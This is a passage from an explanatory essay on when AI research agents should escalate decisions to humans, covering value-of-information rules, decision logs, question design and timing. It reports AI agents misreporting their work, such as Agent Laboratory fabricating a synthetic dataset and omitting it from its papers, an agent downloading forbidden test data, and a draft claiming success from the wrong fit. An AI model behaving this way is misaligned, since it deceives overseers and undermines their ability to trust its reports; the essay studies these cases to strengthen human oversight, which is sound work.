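A better rule starts from what the researcher would gain by answering. The idea is much older than language models. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, discussed how software could combine automation with direct control by the user. His main example was LookOut, an assistant for scheduling and managing meetings, which had to work out whether the user wanted its help. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, set out the calculation. If $p$ is the probability that the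 user has a certain goal, such as scheduling a meeting, the expected utility of acting is

$$p \cdot u(\text{act, goal}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, no goal}).$$

The system does the same calculation for doing nothing and picks the option with the higher expected utility. The right decision therefore depends on both how likely each kind of mistake is and how bad it would be.

Dong and colleagues apply this reasoning to language model agents. The agent assigns a probability to each of several possible versions of what the user wants, then works out how good its best action would be if it acted now. Next, it simulates the user's possible answers to a question, updates the probabilities after each answer, and works out how good its best action would be then. The expected improvement is the question's value of information. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking and picks the question with the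 highest remaining value. It stops asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

For a single fork in an experiment, the calculation becomes very simple. Let $p$ be the chance that the human would choose differently and better than the agent. Let $L$ be the loss that this better choice would avoid, and $c$ the cost of asking. With probability $1-p$ the answer changes nothing or brings no improvement, so its value is zero. With probability $p$ it saves $L$. The expected value of the answer is therefore

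$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p \cdot L = pL,$$

and the agent should escalate when

$$pL > c.$$

The word "better" matters in the definition of $p$. If the researcher would pick a different option purely as a matter of taste, the agent gains nothing by asking her. For the scoring threshold, the better choice is the one that fits the question she wanted to answer.

Here are four choices from the invented experiment, with all costs in hours of the researcher's time. The figures are invented too.

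| Choice | $p$ | $L$ | $pL$ | $c$ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring threshold | 0.25 | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | Asks |
| Data filter | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 0.5 | Asks |
| Which random seed to use | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Decides alone |
| Colours in the plots | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Decides alone |

The loss of 40 hours for the scoring threshold is a week that the researcher would spend following up a finding that doesn't answer her question. With a 25% chance of avoiding it, an answer is worth 10 hours, 20 times what it costs her. She has little reason to prefer one random seed to another, so an answer about the seed is worth about six minutes. (How many seeds to use is a separate choice, and one of the 8 that could change the finding.)

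The table also shows why a single confidence threshold fails. Suppose the agent asks whenever it is less than 90% sure that the researcher would not improve on its choice. It asks about the scoring threshold, where it is 75% sure, but also about the colours, where it is 50% sure. It does not ask about the data filter, where it is 95% sure. No single threshold can fix this, because any threshold high enough to make the agent ask about the data filter also makes it ask about the colours.

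*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. It considers an agent that either acts on its own prediction or hands the decision to a human. A handover costs the human some labour, $c_\ell$, and acting on a wrong prediction costs more, $c_w$. If the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure, the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever its confidence falls below

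$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

This is the same rule as $pL > c$, with $p$ as the chance of being wrong, $L$ as the cost of an error and $c$ as the cost of labour. A fixed confidence threshold therefore works if every mistake costs the same, but in an experiment the threshold has to depend on how much a mistake would cost. The agent should ask about the scoring threshold unless it is at least 98.75% sure, but 90% is enough for the random seed. It should never ask about the colours, because asking costs more than the worst mistake it could make with them.

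### Evidence that stakes matter

Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing two guessing games. A correct answer earned 1 point in the first, where the agent had to identify an animal from a set of 100, and 10 points in the second, where it had to diagnose a patient from 15 diseases. When the agent lost 0.01 points for each question it asked, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they could find. Across all their tasks and question penalties, including tasks in flight recommendation and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

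However, the designers of these games set the value of a right answer in advance, and a research agent isn't given a figure for the harm a misleading result would do. The experiments show that an agent asks better questions when it knows the stakes and takes them into account, but they don't show how well it could estimate the stakes in a real study.

The method of Suri and colleagues applies the same general idea to an agent that fills in the parameters of a tool, such as the date and destination for a booking. A question is worth more the more it raises the probability of getting the whole request right. This increased the agent's coverage of ambiguous tasks by 7 to 39% while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions than strong alternatives. But the method treats every wrong request as equally bad, which would not work for an experiment in which one mistake wastes six minutes and another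 wastes a week.

Their distinction between uncertainty about what the user wants and uncertainty in the model's own predictions is more useful for research. An agent can be certain that its code counts grades of 7 and above, and that this is a common way to do it, without knowing what the researcher means by deception. The $p$ in the formula should reflect uncertainty about what the researcher wants. Some technical doubts are different, because the agent can resolve them by running another test, and a human might know no more than it does.

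### What goes into the numbers

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the burden of asking into the interruption to the human, the time they take to answer, and the delay to the task. Half an hour is a reasonable estimate of this burden for a question that requires the researcher to look at some sample answers. It would be higher in the middle of the night, or if several agents were competing for her attention.

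Their model also lets the agent search for the answer before asking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the researcher's earlier papers define what counts as deceptive, and that a search finds the definition 80% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the definition probably isn't there, and a second search has only a 13% chance. So it makes sense for the agent to search once and, if that fails, ask.

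The loss $L$ is harder to estimate. The figure of 40 hours covers only the researcher's own time. If her lab used the finding to decide whether a model was safe to release, a mistake could do far more harm than wasting a week of her work. But if the agent assumes that every choice could contribute to a disaster, $pL$ exceeds $c$ for nearly everything and the agent goes back to asking 400 questions. One solution is for the researcher to state in the brief what she will use the result for and roughly how large the loss from a wrong answer would be. The agent then only has to estimate how likely a given choice is to lead to a wrong answer.

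The agent will sometimes get these estimates wrong, but many decisions don't need precise ones. It would still ask about the scoring threshold if its estimate of $pL$ were ten times too low. An explicit estimate also gives the researcher something to correct, unlike a general sense of confidence. If she sees that the agent put $p$ at 2% for a choice she would have made differently, she can tell it so.

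For some choices, the agent can measure part of what it would otherwise have to guess. Trying both scoring thresholds on the saved answers will show that the finding depends on which one the researcher chooses, although it won't show which she would prefer. If both had given the same result, asking her would have been much less useful.

### Small choices add up

The formula has a gap when the agent applies it to one choice at a time. Suppose that ten choices each have a 5% chance of shifting the finding away from what the researcher would have got with her own, better choices. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

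$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If a wrong finding would lose her 8 hours, each of the ten choices has a $pL$ of 0.4 hours (5% of 8). That is less than the time lost by asking, so the agent raises none of them. But together they carry a 40% chance of losing 8 hours, an expected loss of about 3.2 hours, so a single question about all ten would be worth asking even if it took her an hour or two to answer. The problem gets worse with more choices, since a hundred with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one error.

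If an agent makes ten independent choices, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. Real choices are rarely independent. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of at least one error is closer to 5%. One answer from a human can then settle all of them. Either way, the agent should look at related choices together.

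The approach of Suri and colleagues allows this. A single question can cover several parameters, and the approach penalizes the agent each time it asks about the same parameter again. In the invented experiment, the judge prompt, the scoring threshold and the treatment of evasive answers all concern what counts as deception. If the agent asked about them separately, the researcher would have to look at much the same sample answers three times.

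An agent can group too many choices into one question. The judge prompt has two options, the threshold has two and evasive answers have three, which makes 12 combinations. A question that listed all 12 would be harder to answer than three separate ones. The agent would do better to ask about the underlying issue, such as whether she is worried about outright lies, half-truths or evasion, and work out the settings from her answer. Bundling unrelated choices is worse still, because she may read only the first few lines and approve everything, including an item she would have changed.

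### A rule set for the invented experiment

The four kinds of rule have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The researcher in the invented experiment could give her agent these instructions:

1. **Reserved decisions.** Ask before choosing or changing the base model or the deception test. Also ask before changing the research question, using synthetic data in place of real data, deleting raw results, or going over the compute budget.
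2. **Departures from the brief.** Report any departure that affects what the experiment measures, which data it uses or which results appear in the report. Log the others and carry on.
3. **Look first.** Before asking what I want, check the brief and my earlier papers once.
4. **Try the options if this is cheap.** If you can compare them using saved answers, do so. If neither the finding nor its meaning changes, pick one and log the comparison.
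5. **Threshold.** For any other choice about data, scoring, analysis, stopping or reporting, estimate $p$ and $L$. Ask if $pL$ is more than half an hour.
6. **Related choices.** Keep a running total of the expected loss from choices that concern the same issue. When it passes half an hour, ask about them together.
7. **Anything else.** If something could change what I would conclude and no other rule covers it, ask.

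Software outside the agent could enforce the budget and the ban on deleting results. The other rules depend on the agent. They would turn the 8 consequential choices into four questions:

| Question to the researcher | Choices it covers | Why the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and which test? | Base model, deception test | Rule 1, before the run starts |
| Should ambiguous training examples stay in? | Data filter | Rule 5: $pL$ is 2 hours |
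| What should count as deceptive? | Judge prompt, scoring threshold, evasive answers | Rules 5 and 6: $pL$ is 10 hours for the threshold alone |
| How much compute is a more reliable result worth? | Number of seeds, stopping time | Rule 6: 0.4 hours each, about 0.8 together |

At half an hour each, the four questions would take two hours of the researcher's time. The agent would probably also raise some of the 392 harmless choices, since it can't know in advance that they are harmless. It can hold the question about deception until the first evasive answers appear, because regrading saved answers takes little work. It should ask about the data filter before training, since a different answer later would mean retraining the model.

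The data filter is also the choice the agent is most likely to miss. The agent raises the question because it estimates $p$ at 5%. At 1%, $pL$ would be 0.4 hours and the researcher would never hear about the filter. If she suspects that ambiguous examples matter for her method, she should add the filter to the reserved decisions in rule 1.

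## Keeping a log of decisions

Under the rules above, the agent in the invented experiment asks the researcher four questions and makes most of its other choices alone. On Monday she needs to find out what it decided alone and whether it should have asked her about any of those decisions. A decision log gives her this information. Agent systems usually also keep a transcript, an activity log and a final summary, but these either omit what she is looking for or make it hard to find.

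### What other records leave out

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, and each tool call with its output. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long, from agents attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks. Its researchers first read a sample of failed attempts. They then compared the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and had a language model label individual messages in a small subset.

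This uncovered a serious fault in the headline result, which was the share of tasks each model solved at least once. In about 30% of its attempts, one model had done almost nothing except refuse, mostly by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, so the Institute couldn't tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks.

Refusals are easy to search for because they use the same few phrases, but no set phrases mark the choice of a scoring threshold. The Institute also notes that its labelling model read only the agents' commentary, one message at a time. A scan like this would miss a threshold of 7 that an agent typed into a script without comment.

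An activity log lists events, such as commands run, files saved and jobs started, with their times. For example, it might show that the agent saved a scoring script at 9:14 on Saturday. This entry is accurate, but the researcher can't tell from it that the script contains a threshold, or that the agent could have used a different one.

People are most likely to read the final summary of all the records, and they rarely notice what is missing from it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no reviewer found were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

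AI agents make omissions like this on their own. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that take research from an idea to a finished paper. One of them, Agent Laboratory, evaluated its method in one run on only part of the dataset it was given. In another run, it made up a synthetic dataset, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. Agent Laboratory left both choices out of the papers it wrote.

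### A log entry for the scoring threshold

Here is what the agent in the invented experiment might write on Saturday at 9:10, before it has tested any trained model:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | The grade from which an answer counts as deceptive |
| Options considered | 5 and up (lies and partly misleading answers); 7 and up (lies only); report both |
| Option taken | 7 and up, provisionally. Will ask the researcher, together with the judge prompt and evasive answers |
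| Reason | The brief doesn't define "deceptive". A lie is deceptive on any definition, but a half-truth may not be |
| Evidence at the time | Before training, 12% of 500 answers got 7 or more and another 18% got 5 or 6. Read 20 of the 5s and 6s: most leave out a fact the user needs. Found no definition in the brief or her earlier papers |
| Results that depend on it | Both deception rates, the headline result and the main plot. Not the training, which stops after a fixed time |
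| Cost of reversal | About a minute, to recount the saved grades |
| What would reopen it | An answer from the researcher, a new judge prompt, or different findings at 5 and 7 |

That evening, the agent tests the first trained model and notes in an update that the method seems to work with a threshold of 5 but not 7. The third condition for reopening the choice now holds.

The first field describes what the choice decides. An entry such as "Set threshold to 7" would be just as accurate, but only someone who knew the code would see why it mattered.

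Listing the options shows that there was something to decide and helps the researcher notice what is missing. For example, a researcher who cares about deception that builds up over a long conversation can see if the agent never considered it. The option taken is the easiest field to fill in, and also the easiest to check, because it should match the code.

A useful reason explains why the chosen option was better than the runner-up. "Standard practice" doesn't do this, because it would fit almost any choice. In the Atlas system, when the agent narrows down its research directions, it must state why the chosen ones serve the research goal better than the next best.

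The evidence field contains what the agent knew when it chose, including any results it had already seen. The record that *Beyond FAIR Data* proposes for AI-controlled instruments also includes the agent's uncertainty. In the invented experiment, the agent could record its estimate of a 25% chance that the researcher would make a better choice, and she could correct that estimate if it looked wrong.

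The next two fields belong together, because the work needed to change a choice depends on what the agent has built on it. In the sample entry, training stops after a fixed time, so a new threshold only requires a recount. If the agent had stopped training when the deception score stopped improving, the threshold would have affected the trained model, and changing the threshold properly would take another six-hour training run.

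The last field records when the agent should come back to a choice. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a log that supports this by linking each decision, such as changing the method, narrowing the question or abandoning a route, to the findings that led to it. If one of those findings turns out to be wrong, the agent can look up which decisions relied on it.

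### Before or after the result

An agent that hasn't seen a result can't choose an option to suit it. By Monday, the agent in the invented experiment could write a sensible reason for either threshold, and the researcher couldn't tell whether it had that reason before it saw the result. In *RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting breaches of research integrity by AI agents, a second model audits the record of a run. This model is instructed to judge each step by the purpose the agent stated when it began the step and to disregard how the agent described it later, which only works if the agent stated a purpose at the time.

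It makes sense for the agent to write the entry early and leave it unchanged, then add an update after the results are in, when it knows more, including whether the choice made any difference. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* used a similar rule, which required its agents to start a new entry each session and forbade them to delete, overwrite or summarise old ones.

Preregistration has a similar purpose. Researchers file a dated plan before they collect data, then report and explain any deviation from it. Gringras did this when he replaced his sycophancy questions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers might otherwise change after seeing early results, including the model version, how much computation each condition gets, which runs to exclude and how to combine the results.

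Unlike a preregistration, a decision log can cover choices that nobody foresaw before the run, such as how to count evasive answers. An early entry works like a small preregistration for that one choice, except that an agent in the middle of a run has nearly always seen some results. In the sample entry, the agent already knows that a threshold of 7 leaves only 12% of answers to improve on. The agent should record this in the entry, since it could have influenced the choice.

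*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) combines a plan with a log. Its agent saves each plan under version control, which keeps dated copies of every file, before starting the experiments that use it. It also marks each claim as exploratory or not, and the records include every instruction from a human. The agent may add to these records but not change them. An agent with full control of its files might be able to backdate an entry, so copying each entry to a place the agent can't edit would be safer.

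### Who writes the entries

The agent is best placed to write the log, because nobody else can say which options it considered. But it won't log a choice it didn't notice, and it may invent alternatives to fill out an entry. In some phases of a run, Atlas tells its agent to list two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible, so the agent may list some only because the instructions asked for them.

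A second model can read the transcript and code afterwards to look for decision points the agent missed, much as Balaji and colleagues did with finished analyses. The main weakness is that the second model can only guess at options the agent considered but never wrote down.

Software can record provenance, meaning which data, code and settings each result came from, without relying on the agent to remember to make an entry, but it has no access to the agent's reasons. Fei and colleagues keep this history separate from the agent's current interpretation of the evidence. From time to time, the agent rebuilds its interpretation from the history, which helps it drop beliefs that the evidence no longer supports. People may not edit files directly or steer the agent off the record, so the history also contains every human intervention. The finished paper refers to a "companion study", and the history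 shows that this was the system's own earlier draft, written when it had split the project in two.

A good provenance record also makes a choice easier to reverse. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its code, data and reports at every step. During a study of proteins, an AI auditor found that the system had downloaded test data against its instructions, and identified the round in which it did so. The team went back to the end of the fifth round, tightened the restrictions, and continued instead of starting again.

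Nobody seems to have compared these three kinds of author directly, but their strengths suggest dividing the work among them. The agent would write the options, the reason for the choice and the conditions for reopening it. Software would add the times, the settings that actually ran and the results that depend on them. A second model would then search for decisions with no entry.

### How much to write down

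If the agent wrote a full entry for each of its 400 choices, the researcher would need almost seven hours to read them at a minute each. *Beyond FAIR Data* suggests that when scientists operate instruments themselves, software should record the routine operations and the scientists should explain only choices that shape the project, such as why they changed the sample or stopped the experiment.

An AI agent could follow a similar rule, writing a full entry for any choice about data, scoring, analysis, stopping or reporting, and a single line for everything else. If 40 of the 400 choices needed full entries, the researcher could read those entries in 40 minutes. When the agent applies one rule many times, for example to drop 200 ambiguous training examples, that is one choice and needs only one entry.

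Single-line entries are still worth keeping because the agent may misjudge what is routine. One participant in the Atlas interviews found out by accident that the sample size had been limited to 20. A line in the log reading "sample size: 20" would have been enough to alert them.

### The Atlas decision tree

Suh and colleagues designed Atlas so that researchers could see an agent's decisions without reading the whole run in order. It displays the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and one node for each turn the agent took. Branches show the paths the agent pursued, those it deferred, and those it ruled out, with its reasons. Clicking a node shows what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was supposed to serve the goal. The tree relies on notes the agent writes about its decisions at each turn.

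The team tested Atlas with 14 researchers who use AI agents in their work. Each supplied two research questions, and the team had an agent investigate both. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers that the agent had found. Each participant reviewed one run with Atlas and the other with a standard layout of a chat window and a document viewer, and the order varied between participants. They had 20 minutes per run for six tasks, one of which was to find a decision they would have made differently or a path the agent had declined. They then rated each tool. These are the median ratings:

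| Measure | Standard layout | Atlas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the agent chose, why, and what it set aside (1–7) | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.0002 |
| Making sense of what the run produced (1–7) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.0005 |
| Workload (0–20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.0004 |

All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Eight used the deferred and ruled-out paths as a list of things to try next. Three found it easier to stay oriented in the standard layout, though two of them thought this was because they were still learning the new tool.

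The standard layout contained the same deferred and ruled-out paths, but participants had to find them in a long sequence of messages. This suggests that recording these paths isn't enough if the reviewer can't easily find them.

However, these ratings measure how well people felt they understood the run. Nobody checked whether they found more of the agent's bad decisions, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether Atlas makes people better at verifying results. A clear display of an incomplete log might even make a reviewer overconfident. Six of the participants then used Atlas for about a week, and their experiences were mixed. One had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had worked, then saw in the tree that the agent had never obtained the dataset. But two others looked for the reasoning behind a decision and found only a record of what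 had happened.

### Whether records help reviewers find errors

Luo and his co-authors measured how many faults a reviewer catches with and without the records. They collected 200 AI-run projects for each of four kinds of fault, half with the fault and half without. Some faults had occurred naturally, and the team planted others. A language model reviewed each project twice, once with only the finished paper and once with the paper, logs and code. The results were:

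| Fault | Caught with paper only | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with paper only | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the reviewer was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged almost a third of the sound projects. The largest improvements were for faults that are easy to conceal in a paper. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the logs rather than the code, and the reviewer was a model from early 2025.

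Queen and colleagues used newer models in a similar test. They took 50 claims from their own system's final report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They measured its success with an F1 score, which is 1 if the auditor flags every altered claim and no others. Their strongest auditor scored 0.965 with the system's structured records and 0.268 with only the report.

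The same auditor did less well with the records of two other research systems. In one case, a report had dropped a warning about reusing data, and all three auditors that checked the report's claim missed the problem. The information needed to catch it was in the record but scattered across notes from several experiments, much like the rejected options in the standard layout of the Atlas study.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper that the team's system had written. Four received the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the full record and an AI auditor to question, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny and only the second had the AI auditor, so the experiment can't show how much the record itself helped.

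Both papers support keeping good records, but neither tested a decision log with the fields in the sample entry. In the tests by Queen and colleagues, each altered claim contradicted the record, so the answer was always there. A threshold of 7 doesn't contradict anything, so a reviewer has to know what the experiment is for to question it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 72 student research projects in which AI reviewers reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. A log entry would at least show a choice like this threshold to a human who can judge it.

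People outside a project often don't have its records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its choice. Luo et al. gave Agent Laboratory a list of 20 benchmarks, in a new random order each time, and asked it to pick four. It picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a selection. An agent choosing at random would do that about once in 4,845 runs. Order also affected which metrics it reported. When one of two equally valid metrics was listed first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When the other was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20.

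An agent that chose four benchmarks because they came first on a list would probably not say so if it had to explain the choice. It might write that they covered a good range of difficulty. That could be true, so a reviewer who checked the explanation against the benchmarks would find nothing wrong. Newer systems may depend less on list order, but they can still give an accurate reason that did not lead to the choice.

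Most of the other fields in the sample entry are easier to check:

| Field | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and option taken | Compare with the code and settings that ran | Whether the entry leaves out a related choice |
| Options considered | Look for them in the transcript before the choice | Whether the agent took them seriously |
| Reason | See whether the choice changes when only the order or wording of the options does | Why the agent really chose the option |
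| Evidence at the time | Compare the time of the entry with the times of the results | How much weight the agent gave to each piece |
| Results that depend on it | Change the option and see which results move | Effects that appear only in combination with other choices |
| Cost of reversal | Use provenance records to find what the agent would have to redo | Delays that nobody foresaw |
| What would reopen it | Check whether any of the conditions now holds | Whether they were the right conditions |

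Even the simplest of these checks can fail if a model does it. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested how well language models find mismatches between real papers and their code, and the best models detected only 46.7% of them. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing agent-written papers, points out that some mismatches can't be seen until someone runs the code. A log entry may be easier to check than a paper because it is much shorter and more specific, but the researcher shouldn't assume that a model will notice if the log gives a threshold of 7 and the script uses 5. For a setting like this, ordinary software can compare the two numbers.

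To check the agent's stated reason, the researcher can borrow the random ordering that Luo and his co-authors used. She could make ten copies of the agent's conversation up to just before it chose the threshold, then ask for a decision in each, listing 5 first in half of the copies and 7 first in the other half. If the agent usually picks whichever comes first, she should ignore its stated reason and decide for herself. If it picks 7 every time, the order probably isn't the cause, but something else that the log entry doesn't mention could be.

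## How and when to put a choice to a human

The researcher in the invented experiment would rather choose the scoring threshold herself than spend Monday checking the agent's reasons for choosing it. To choose it from her phone on a Saturday night, she needs the agent to explain in its question what she is deciding.

### What a question needs to contain

Software engineers have worked out much of the format for these requests. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that a coding agent stop at any decision it cannot or should not make and send a request containing the question, the options it considered, the relevant parts of the specification, and the consequences of each option. In one example, an agent is writing code that lists refunds. The specification requires the code to split the list into pages but doesn't say how, and the existing code does this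 in two ways. The agent recommends the one suited to a list that mostly grows at the end, and an engineer replies in one line. The answer stays with the specification, so the next agent with the same problem won't need to ask.

In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the company IdeaHorizon describes its own research agents, whose questions also include a recommendation and the facts behind it. If the agent changes the list of options, the system treats this as a new question and rejects any reply to the old one. Otherwise, a researcher who typed "2" could choose an option she never saw. The system also saves all work before it asks, so that an answer can't refer to something a crash has wiped out.

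An experiment that runs over a weekend also needs a default option and a deadline. A sensible deadline is the point when the answer becomes harder to apply. For the data filter, that is when training starts, and for the scoring threshold, it is when the agent starts writing its report. The default should be easy to undo, so it may differ from the recommendation. For example, an agent might recommend the larger base model but start with the smaller one if nobody answers, because a failed run on the smaller model wastes less compute.

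Requiring all these fields doesn't guarantee good answers. In one of IdeaHorizon's projects, a check required a numerical threshold for refuting a claim about a historical topic that had nothing to measure. The model made up two thresholds, gaps of 20 and 30 years. An agent that has to state how each option will affect the finding may also make up an answer, so the form should accept "I don't know".

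### The scoring question, asked badly and well

Here is a bad version of the question about the scoring threshold:

> Should DECEPTION_THRESHOLD be 5 or 7? I recommend 7, which is standard. Please confirm.

The researcher could answer this message in five seconds without realising that she had decided what her experiment measures. The agent names a setting without describing the choice, doesn't mention that the finding depends on that choice, and gives "standard" as its only reason. She also can't tell what the agent will do if she is asleep.

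A better version, which the agent sends on Saturday evening after testing the first trained model, might look like this:

> **Which answers should count as deceptive?** Could you reply by 6 p.m. on Sunday, when I start writing the report? You will probably need half an hour. Your brief doesn't define "deceptive", and I found no definition in your earlier papers. The headline figure could cover (A) only outright lies or (B) both lies and half-truths, which are true statements that leave out a fact the user needs. I could also (C) report lies and half-truths as two separate headline figures. A and B lead to different conclusions about whether your method works. I have attached ten sample answers, five lies and five half-truths. The results are in the log, but I suggest you choose before you look at them. I recommend C, because I don't know which kind of deception worries you. If you don't reply,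 I will do C and mark it provisional. Changing it later takes about a minute. The model also dodges some questions, and some of its false statements may be honest mistakes. I am counting both separately for now. Would you treat them differently?

The last paragraph covers the two related choices, the treatment of evasive answers and the judge prompt.

In the message, the agent tells her that the choice matters, but not which option favours her method. If she saw that half-truths had fallen by 11 points and lies by 1, she might find it hard to judge the definition on its merits. The agent's recommendation can also sway her. She can still look at the log.

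IdeaHorizon's agents ran into this problem in an overnight physics study. They were estimating the critical temperature of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism whose exact solution is known. Their plan, fixed in advance, counted the attempt as a success if a weighted fit gave an estimate within two standard errors of the exact value. The weighted estimate was off by 2.8 standard errors, and an unweighted one was off by 1.17. The first complete draft described the weighted fit but gave the unweighted number and reported the result as a success. Four rounds of automated review missed the mismatch before a human caught it. The system then showed both fits and changed its verdict to failure. No one needed to ask which fit to use, because the plan had specified the weighted one.

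### How early to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes over a run. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps an agent would normally need. The agents couldn't ask for it themselves. The study used four models and three sets of tasks, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, for two of the sets:

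| Task and missing information | Never missing | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair: the goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair: which data to use | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

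In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the run as at the start, but by 30% it had lost most of its value. In code repair, even an answer 90% of the way through was much better than none. In the third set, simulated office work, timing had little effect, partly because the agents usually failed anyway.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but the table doesn't support this for code repair. The clearest support comes from questions about which data to use in the tool-use tasks, though each row of the table is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. In three places, agents that got the information late did better than agents that had it from the start, which is probably noise.

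The explanation that Gulati and colleagues offer is more useful for experiments than the percentages. If $C(t)$ is the share of the work up to time $t$ that depends on the missing information, then the value of an answer at that time is at most

$$V(0)\,(1 - C(t)),$$

where $V(0)$ is its value at the start. The agent can't recover work that it has already built on a wrong assumption. This suggests asking about the base model and the deception test before the run starts, because almost everything depends on them. The scoring threshold is also a question about the goal, but training for a fixed time doesn't depend on it, so $C(t)$ stays near zero and the agent can ask on Saturday evening.

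Waiting can also improve the question. On Friday, the agent couldn't have attached examples of the trained model's half-truths or known that the model would dodge questions.

The models in the study didn't time their questions well when they decided for themselves when to ask. Gulati and colleagues ran another 300 sessions of office tasks in which they let the agents ask questions and told them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but a researcher can avoid relying on a model's timing by stating in the brief which questions it must ask before training.

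### What to do while waiting

An agent that has asked a question can stop, do other work, carry on with the default, or try both options.

The simplest way to put a choice to a human is to stop and wait for an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that pauses, notifies a human by email or chat, and resumes once the human approves. The disadvantage is that a run can stop early and stay stopped. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes agents that extend a software specification along with its code. When a human supervises, a run ends once the agents can do nothing more without a human decision, which in practice happens early.

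The same system has an unsupervised mode, in which an automated stand-in provisionally answers the agents' questions if its confidence is at least 0.6 and leaves the rest for the human. Each of its answers stays on a list until the human accepts or rejects it. If she rejects one, the agents have to retract the work that assumed it before the project can pass its final check. Without the list, a researcher could easily forget that a result was provisional.

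The agents in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) keep working with the information they have and drop any steps that later input makes invalid, but they wait for a final go-ahead before taking steps that aren't safe to take early. An agent running an experiment could likewise train a model on the default data but wait for an answer before deleting raw results or publishing anything.

An invented example shows when each approach is cheapest. At 10 a.m. on Saturday, the agent asks whether to keep the ambiguous training examples, and the researcher will answer at 8 p.m. Training takes six hours. The agent also has four hours of work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as checking the judge's grades. A machine costs $20 an hour while in use. If the agent knew the answer at 10 a.m., it would finish everything by 8 p.m. These are the expected extra costs of not knowing it:

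| What the agent does | 5% chance that she rejects the default; delay costs $10 an hour | 50% chance; $10 an hour | 50% chance; $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | $100 | $100 | $500 |
| Does the other work, then waits | $60 | $60 | $300 |
| Trains on the default, then does the other work | **$9** | $90 | $210 |
| Trains both ways on two machines | $120 | $120 | **$120** |

In the second column of costs, doing the other work and then waiting is cheapest, at $60. The $9 in the first column is the 5% chance that the default is wrong multiplied by the $180 cost of retraining ($120 in computing and $60 in delay).

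If an hour of delay costs $d$ and an hour of computing costs $m$, taking the default is better than waiting as long as the chance that the researcher rejects it is below

$$\frac{d}{d+m}.$$

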